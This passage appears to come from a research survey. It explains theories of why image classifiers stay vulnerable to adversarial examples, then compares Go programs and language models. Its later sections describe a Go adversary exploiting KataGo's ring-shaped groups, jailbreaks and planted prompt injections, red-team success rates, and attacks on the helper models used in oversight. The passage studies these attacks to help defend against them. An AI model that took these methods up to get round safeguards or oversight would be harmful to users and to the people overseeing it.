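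This all fits the data theory, as do the gains from outside images. The gains from synthetic images are harder to explain. Schmidt's lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that trains an image generator on its n examples and then learns from the generator's output. The generator behind the 2023 record of about 71% was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so those images must have contained enough information to reach that score, at least on this test set. Before 2023, the main limit was how much of that information adversarial training could extract.

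### One strong feature and many weak ones

In Schmidt's model, enough data makes a classifier both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a model in which no amount of data does. It again has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise
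- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η · y and variance 1, where η is small

Each weak feature predicts the label poorly on its own, but if η = 3/√d, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from η · y to −η · y, which gives the weak features the same distribution they have in the other class. The strong feature is ±1, so a change this small can't flip its sign.

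The bound on robust accuracy follows from two probabilities. A feature "points to" a class if it is drawn from that class's distribution. The first probability, a, is the chance that the classifier predicts a different class when both kinds of feature point to the same one. The second, b, is the chance that it predicts the strong feature's class when the two kinds conflict.

Without an attack, the weak features always point to the right class. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, and then the classifier errs with probability a. Otherwise they conflict, and siding with the strong feature is the error:

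clean error = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. Siding with the strong feature is now right whenever the strong feature is right:

robust accuracy = p · b + (1 − p) · a

If the clean error is at most δ and p is at least one half, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · [ (1 − p) · b + p · a ] ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

If the strong feature is right for 95% of inputs (p = 0.95), a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can have at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19% robust accuracy. The strong feature conflicts with the other features on the 5% of inputs where it is wrong, and a classifier that errs on only 1% of inputs can follow it in at most a fifth of those conflicts. The attack creates the same conflict on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs. With 96%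 clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

Nobody knows p for real images, so leaderboard results can't confirm or refute the bound, and each new record only raises the minimum value p could have. If a ten-class benchmark behaved like this model, p would have to be at least 0.77 to allow the results of Mądry's 2018 network and at least about 0.95 to allow those of Wu's 2025 vision transformer.

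The attack in this model is also questionable because, according to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), it doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. Suppose an input belongs to class +1 but its strong feature is −1. After the attack, both kinds of feature point to −1, so −1 has become the better answer. The better answer also changes for most other inputs, because the weak features together are much better evidence than the strong one. An ideal observer who knew the distribution would therefore change its answer after the attack, whereas people looking at an attacked photograph usually don't.

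### Clean errors and boundary errors

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, gave a simpler example of the trade-off. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every input correctly has a clean error of 0%, but an attacker can move any input into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust, with an error of 50% on both measures.

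Their split of robust error into clean error and boundary error (pictures that a network gets right until someone attacks them) can also be applied to the leaderboard:

| Network | Robust error | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | 55.96% | 12.86% | 43.10% |
| Gowal, 2020 | 34.13% | 8.90% | 25.23% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 26.29% | 6.32% | 19.97% |
| Wu, 2025 | 25.03% | 4.24% | 20.79% |

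Clean error and boundary error both roughly halved between 2018 and 2024. If the networks had already been at the limit of an unavoidable trade-off, one should have risen as the other fell. In the last step, however, from Bartoldson's network to Wu's transformer, robust accuracy rose only because clean error fell, and boundary error rose slightly. This is the pattern to expect near such a limit, but one pair of networks is too little evidence that there is one.

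### Useful but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that real images contain patterns like Tsipras's weak features. These patterns predict the label well, but people can't interpret them, and small changes to the image can reverse them.

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
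2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Put it in a new training set with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on altered pictures with new labels that looked wrong, and it did well on unaltered test pictures. Only the fragile features in the training pictures matched the new labels, so those features must be useful on real pictures too. The team also built a training set that kept only the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced fairly robust networks.

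Tsipras and colleagues had seen something similar in a linear classifier that separated handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. A classifier they trained in the ordinary way on only a few strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

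If this theory is right, a robust network has to give up information that an ordinary one can use, and neither more data nor a larger network will restore it. The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since different networks learn the same fragile patterns. These patterns don't seem limited to everyday photographs, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports.

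Some researchers dispute that these patterns are real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examined them under other kinds of training, such as self-supervised learning, which doesn't use labels. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), work from 2023 found them useful only in supervised learning. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test pictures on which fragile features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one network's particular weights rather than these features. Better training could in principle remove such blind spots, so the loss of information would explain only part of the gap.

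A newer theory attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that attacks exploit this interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial examples in a small test model without superposition, and that robust accuracy fell steadily as superposition increased. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to Ilyas's theory. Adversarially trained models kept fewer features, and those they dropped had interfered more with the rest. If the same holds in large networks, more dimensions might let a network keep features that it now has to drop, in which case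 increasing network size would improve robustness after all.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, make the most direct case for size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small L means that a small attack can't move the output far. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with N parameters, they prove that

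L ≥ about √( n · d / N )

leaving out factors for the noise and some logarithms. A model with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but its L is at least around √d. To fit the data with an L that doesn't grow with d, it needs about n · d parameters.

The law rests on three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.
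- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property, and so do mixtures of them for the purposes of the law.
- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow.

The proof is a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels with probability at most about exp(−n · d/L²). A family with N parameters contains roughly exp(N) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, N must be at least about n · d/L², which rearranges to the law that L must be at least about √(n · d/N).

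Bubeck and Sellke applied this law to real benchmarks in a discussion they called highly speculative. They used an "effective" dimension smaller than the number of pixels, because pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than that. For MNIST the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters, while Mądry's experiments had found robust networks with between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet it gives 10 to 100 billion, at a time when the largest robust networks had under a billion. The ImageNet estimate uses the full collection of 14 million pictures. With the benchmark's usual training set of 1.28 million, it falls to between 1 and 10 billion.

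Wang's AdvXL network has one billion parameters, which puts it at the bottom of the lower range, and it reached 71.0%. It is a poor test of the law because it trained on about 1.3 billion additional images. The required size grows in proportion to the number of training examples, but only for a network that fits its training data below the noise level. A network that trains on each image only a few times may never fit the data that closely.

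CIFAR-10 is a better test of whether size is enough. Even if every pixel value counts as a dimension, n · d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, yet it reached only 57.14% robust accuracy without additional images. The law gives a minimum size for fitting the training images smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee robustness on new images, where robust overfitting occurs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) has begun to connect the law with robust overfitting by proving that overfitting on clean data creates a gap between training and test performance under attack.

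Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law's conclusion does not apply if training stops at the noise level, and they cite Rice's early stopping as support. Their theorem is also limited as applied to the leaderboard because it measures changes by total size (ℓ2) instead of the largest single change (ℓ∞), though they expect a similar result for ℓ∞.

Later papers have made the law more general and more exact. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the three assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives explicit constants for the original law, and they show that it guarantees little at realistic sizes. For 95% confidence, the number of examples times the square of the margin by which the model beats the noise level must be at least 4,096 · ln 320. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples, the margin must be at least 0.69. Labels between −1 and 1 have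 a variance of at most 1, so the guarantee applies only if the labels are mostly noise. The law is useful for estimating how model size should grow with the amount of data, but not for calculating how many parameters a particular benchmark needs.

### The distance between classes

A trade-off like the one in Zhang's strips is unavoidable only if pictures of different classes lie very close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each picture is from the nearest training picture with a different label, using the largest difference in any pixel value as the distance. The table gives the smallest distances on a scale where the full pixel range is 1.

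| Benchmark | Twice the attack budget | Training to training | Test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every dataset, the smallest distance between pictures of different classes is more than twice the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by 54 or more levels out of 255 in at least one pixel, and attacking both pictures with a budget of 8 levels could bring them at most 16 levels closer. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy pictures.

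Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect classifier exists for any classes at least 2r apart. It picks the class nearest to the picture. An attacker who moves a cat picture by less than r leaves it closer to the cats than to any other class, so the answer doesn't change. The paper concludes that the trade-off in Tsipras's model isn't inevitable for real pictures. The classes in that model overlap because its weak features follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit.

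The proof is far from practical because it requires access to every possible picture of each class. A real classifier learns from a limited set of examples, and a new picture of a cat may be closer in pixel values to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. The separation is also a weak condition, because two pictures count as 54 levels apart if one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two photographs.

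In Bartoldson's human test, most raters thought some attacked pictures showed another class, such as a dog instead of a horse. If people are right that such a picture shows a dog, a dog picture exists within 8 levels of a horse picture. The classes as people see them are therefore apparently not well separated, even though CIFAR-10's own pictures are. Yang's classifier would still score 100% on the benchmark, partly by labeling that dog picture a horse.

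Most pictures present no such conflict, and Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to poor generalisation. One adversarially trained network got 43.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 test pictures right, about 50 points less than on the training pictures. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped the TRADES networks. In one of them, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack narrowed from 42.7 to 26.5 points, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Schmidt and Rice also point to poor generalisation, but Yang and colleagues attribute it more to training methods than to the number of pictures.

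Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) reach a similar conclusion for two-class problems in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. If a classifier can be arbitrarily complex, robustness with budget ε moves the decision boundary away from its ideal position by at most an amount proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. This bound limits only the distance the boundary moves, so the loss of accuracy depends on how many pictures lie near the boundary.

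### The definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the trade-off to the training loss. Let P(x) be the true class probabilities for a picture x, f the network's estimate of them, and D a measure of the difference. For a changed picture x′ within the budget, the usual loss and their replacement, SCORE, are

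usual: max over x′ of D( P(x), f(x′) )

SCORE: max over x′ of D( P(x′), f(x′) )

Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for a picture and 0.6 for a slightly blurrier version within the perturbation budget. A network that outputs exactly those probabilities is perfect, but the usual loss penalises it for not outputting 0.9 both times, so training produces a network that is too smooth.

Pang and colleagues also use this to explain robust overfitting. Past a certain point, lowering the usual loss moves the network away from the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example, they used a distance in place of D in the usual loss. The error measured by SCORE began to rise once that loss had fallen to about 0.12, the level set by how much the true probabilities vary within the budget.

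Nobody knows P for real images, so SCORE can't be computed directly. Pang and colleagues proved that a loss based on distances can be used in its place, and they replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in TRADES with squared error. The clean accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million synthetic images rose from 86.94% to 88.57%, while its robust accuracy barely changed, from 63.58% to 63.74%. They used half as many epochs as the original recipe.

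Some of the improvement probably came from lowering β, the weight on stability. With squared error and β = 6, a WideResNet-28-10 had 86.64% clean accuracy, close to the original recipe's 85.97%. Lowering β to 4 raised clean accuracy to 87.89% with almost no change in robust accuracy. The new loss also raised robust accuracy by only 0.16 points, much less than better synthetic images did, so most of the gap remains.

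Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when training data is limited, but expect it to shrink as the data grows. They don't propose a new score for the benchmark, which measures only whether the predicted label stays correct. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. The human test suggests that this assumption fails for several percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, and changing the training loss can't fix those cases.

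## Whether the same lag appears in other AI systems

Most of these theories could apply to text or game positions as well as to images, and some researchers see the slow progress on image benchmarks as a warning about AI in general. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave that warning to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

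### The argument from image benchmarks

The argument has five steps.

1. The image problem is small, and the pixel budget defines it exactly.
2. Researchers can test defences automatically. If gradient descent can train a network, it can also attack it, and Carlini said he could check a new defence within two days.
3. Researchers have written over 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years, and the best networks still fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.
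4. Making a general AI system reliable is at least as hard, because nobody can write down exactly what it must never do and its attackers have more freedom.
5. Worst-case reliability should therefore trail average-case ability in other AI systems too.

Carlini thinks robustness matters even where nobody is attacking, because if a determined attacker can't make a system fail in some way, it is very unlikely to fail that way by chance. Bartoldson and colleagues wrote that the lack of a strong defence for such a simple dataset suggests that making foundation models robust "may be impractical or even impossible". Foundation models are large, general models such as those behind chatbots.

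The research nonprofit FAR.AI made a fuller case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system use a helper system to train or check it. For example, a helper might score the main system's answers while training pushes the main system towards higher scores. If the helper has weaknesses, that training amounts to an attack on it. The essay also describes a "robustness tax", the ability a system gives up to become robust. A defended ImageNet classifier from 2022 had 84% clean accuracy, which ordinary networks had reached four years earlier.

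FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. That is a much lower bar than 100% on RobustBench, so the image benchmark results provide little direct evidence about these probabilities.

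The fourth step is the weakest. Carlini acknowledged that the image problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the network and can change every pixel. He also agreed that text might be easier to defend. An image classifier may take a million continuous numbers as input, while a prompt might have a thousand positions, each filled by one of about a hundred thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

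The conclusion can also mean several things, each of which needs separate evidence. Robustness might not improve as systems become more capable. It might improve, but more slowly than capability. Or attackers might keep the advantage however fast robustness improves.

### Go programs before and after defences

Go is a good test of whether great ability brings robustness, because the best programs play far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons to expect robustness in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, and a Go program should not have to trade ability for robustness, since its whole task is to beat opponents.

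Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones, which people easily learn to handle. Other strong Go programs have the same weakness, and one of the researchers learned to beat several of them without a computer's help.

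KataGo chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits", and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. The weakness remained with more search, and the adversary could beat KataGo even at ten million visits.

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. The updated program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the updated program and against two other defences. In one, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

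| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row shows one adversary, and different adversaries did best at different amounts of search. The one that won 91% of its games exploited an entirely new weakness, but most of the others used variations on the ring. These variations look much the same to people, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed on the next, a failure similar to robust overfitting on images.

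The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% at that setting against the undefended program. But the new adversaries still needed relatively little compute. The one that won 81% at 512 visits needed less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it beat, and the one that won 42% at 65,536 visits needed 26%.

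These percentages overstate the compute needed for defence, because they compare the compute used for an attack with that used to train a whole Go program. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Each known weakness therefore took relatively little compute to fix, but the attackers kept winning because they always found another. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

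### Model size and adversarial training in language models

Attacks on language models include jailbreaks, which get the model to give harmful answers, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in material the model reads. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, so a lower number is better.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models resist attacks better, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly used models trained to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, because this makes it clear whether an attack has worked.

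Without adversarial training, the effect of model size varied from task to task. When the models judged film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam detection, making a model 50 times larger made attacks succeed more often. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

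Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image models have lost clean accuracy when trained this way. Large models kept most of their protection against a slightly different attack, but no model was reliably protected against a very different attack.

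Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs for a success rate of 2% as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the relationship is roughly a straight line:

attack compute = constant × (defence compute)^s

The slope s was below 1 for every model size plotted, so when a defender doubles their compute, an attacker can keep up by less than doubling theirs. If s were 0.5, for example, an attacker could match a hundredfold increase in defence compute with a tenfold increase in their own. But larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. The models in this study were much smaller than today's leading ones, so it doesn't show whether those have reached that point.

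*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found mixed results on model size. It tested three reward models, which score other models' answers and are the kind of helper that worries FAR.AI. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion, and one attack worked better as model size increased.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports the opposite trend for 21 models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. It measures robustness as the largest disturbance at which a model's accuracy stays above 70%. Among models that could do the task, those with more capacity generally tolerated larger disturbances. The paper also calls 70% accuracy without an attack a prerequisite for robustness, but that follows from the measure, since a model that starts below 70% can't stay above it.

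In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the compute an attacker needs for a 50% success rate. Making a model about 15 times larger raised this compute 20-fold for a compute-heavy attack that uses the model's gradients, but only 2.8-fold for a lighter one that uses ready-made prompts. Most of the 20-fold rise probably comes from running a larger model, since each step of the gradient attack also takes about 15 times as much compute. Success rates within ten attempts are a better guide to resistance, and they fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack and from 99% to 94% for the ready-made prompts.

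Later training can also make a model less robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one model after each stage of its training. A low-effort attack succeeded on 50% of harmful requests after the model learned from example answers, 67% after it learned from preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which produces the version developers normally release.

### Longer reasoning

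Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they can use more or less compute to do so. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against attacks they had not been adversarially trained to resist.

On tasks with clear rules, longer reasoning often made the model more resistant to attacks. In one test, the model answered questions from a web page that contained planted instructions, and with enough reasoning the attacks stopped working in most settings. Longer reasoning also avoids the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, since it generally improves ordinary performance too.

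Longer reasoning gave less protection against requests for harmful information. An automated attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which sometimes counted answers as successful attacks even when the model's own rules allowed them.

They also had 40 people try to break o1-preview's rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The attackers succeeded at every level, but the average number of attempts before a success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, with little change across the three levels in between. Attacks that had worked at one level were less likely to work at higher ones, with success falling from 36% at the lowest level to 19% at the highest.

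*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller, open models more robust, but makes them less robust when an attacker can access the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning adds the most robustness to models that already have some, for example from adversarial training, so it is a poor replacement for that training.

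### Objections to the comparison with images

One reason to doubt the analogy is that attacks on language models have no perturbation limit ε, since someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. A language model's attack success rate and a classifier's robust accuracy therefore measure different things, so a plateau in one doesn't predict a plateau in the other.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues argue in *Position* that robustness is a harder problem for language models because there is no natural limit to put on the attacker. An image benchmark has to limit how much the attacker can change an image, since otherwise the attacker could simply replace a cat with a dog. A language model, however, should withhold certain information whatever the prompt. Researchers also have trouble defining a successful attack, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Many studies use another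 language model to make this judgement, and that model also makes mistakes.

Unlike an image classifier, which has to choose a label, a language model can also refuse. In one way this makes defense simpler, because a model that never explains how to make explosives is safe on that point whatever else it gets wrong. But *Position* argues that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to show that a model will never reveal it. A model that refuses everything is also useless. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) distinguishes refusal from robustness, since much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under adaptive attack came from declining to engage.

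Companies also protect the system around a model. They can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. RobustBench's white-box attacker faces none of these measures. This is probably the best objection, because it applies to the systems people use. *Position* accepts that such measures have clearly helped users, but argues that complicated, secret defences are difficult for outsiders to test and that untested security has failed badly before.

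Developers can also patch a model when they discover an attack. In Go, patching worked very well against known attacks and poorly against new ones. But Tseng and colleagues attacked a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas a company can change its model while an attacker is still working on it. Frequent patches also make progress harder to measure, because companies often don't announce them and researchers can't be sure which version they tested.

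Evaluation is therefore the biggest difference between the two problems. Carlini thought language models might prove easier to defend, but he doubted that anyone would be able to tell. *Position* reports that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do, so a low attack success rate in an automated test is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat 12 recent defences, mostly with success rates above 90%, although the papers that introduced those defences had reported almost no failures. The image audits of 2018 and 2020 had much the same result.

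*Position* recommends that researchers also work on smaller, exactly defined problems, like the one the pixel budget once provided. The slow progress on image benchmarks is a reason to expect only modest gains on such problems, but researchers could at least tell whether defences were improving.

### Which claims the evidence supports

| Claim | Images | Go | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness improves with capability | Mainly with adversarial training | Somewhat, with more search | Unreliably with size, more reliably with adversarial training or longer reasoning |
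| It improves more slowly than ability | Depends on the benchmark, period and unit | Not measured over time | Unclear |
| The attacker keeps the advantage | Yes | Yes, against all three defences | Yes so far, though attacks cost more |

The clearest evidence that ability can far exceed robustness comes from Go, where a program that beats every professional loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. This is a gap at one point in time. Nobody has tracked the strength and robustness of Go programs year by year, so the studies can't show which has grown faster.

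Some recent figures suggest that language models' robustness has improved faster than their ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models that came out six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for certain kinds of harmful request. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed to find a general way around the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. The institute also estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months, which would be growth by a factor of about 1.7 in six months.

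This comparison is only suggestive, because hours of an attacker's effort and the length of a completed task are different units, and two models are too few to show a trend. The institute also found that protection varied between models and kinds of request. Robustness can also fall from one release to the next. In the 2026 red-team study, attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the next minor release.

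The evidence that attackers keep the advantage is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. These results show that attacks remain possible, but they are weaker evidence of how many people could carry them out.

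Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile. Security engineers judge other computer systems by their "work factor", the effort needed to break in. A rise from minutes to several hours of expert work is real progress on this measure and would deter many casual attackers. It would do much less to stop a well-funded group, or anyone who can reuse an attack that someone else has found.
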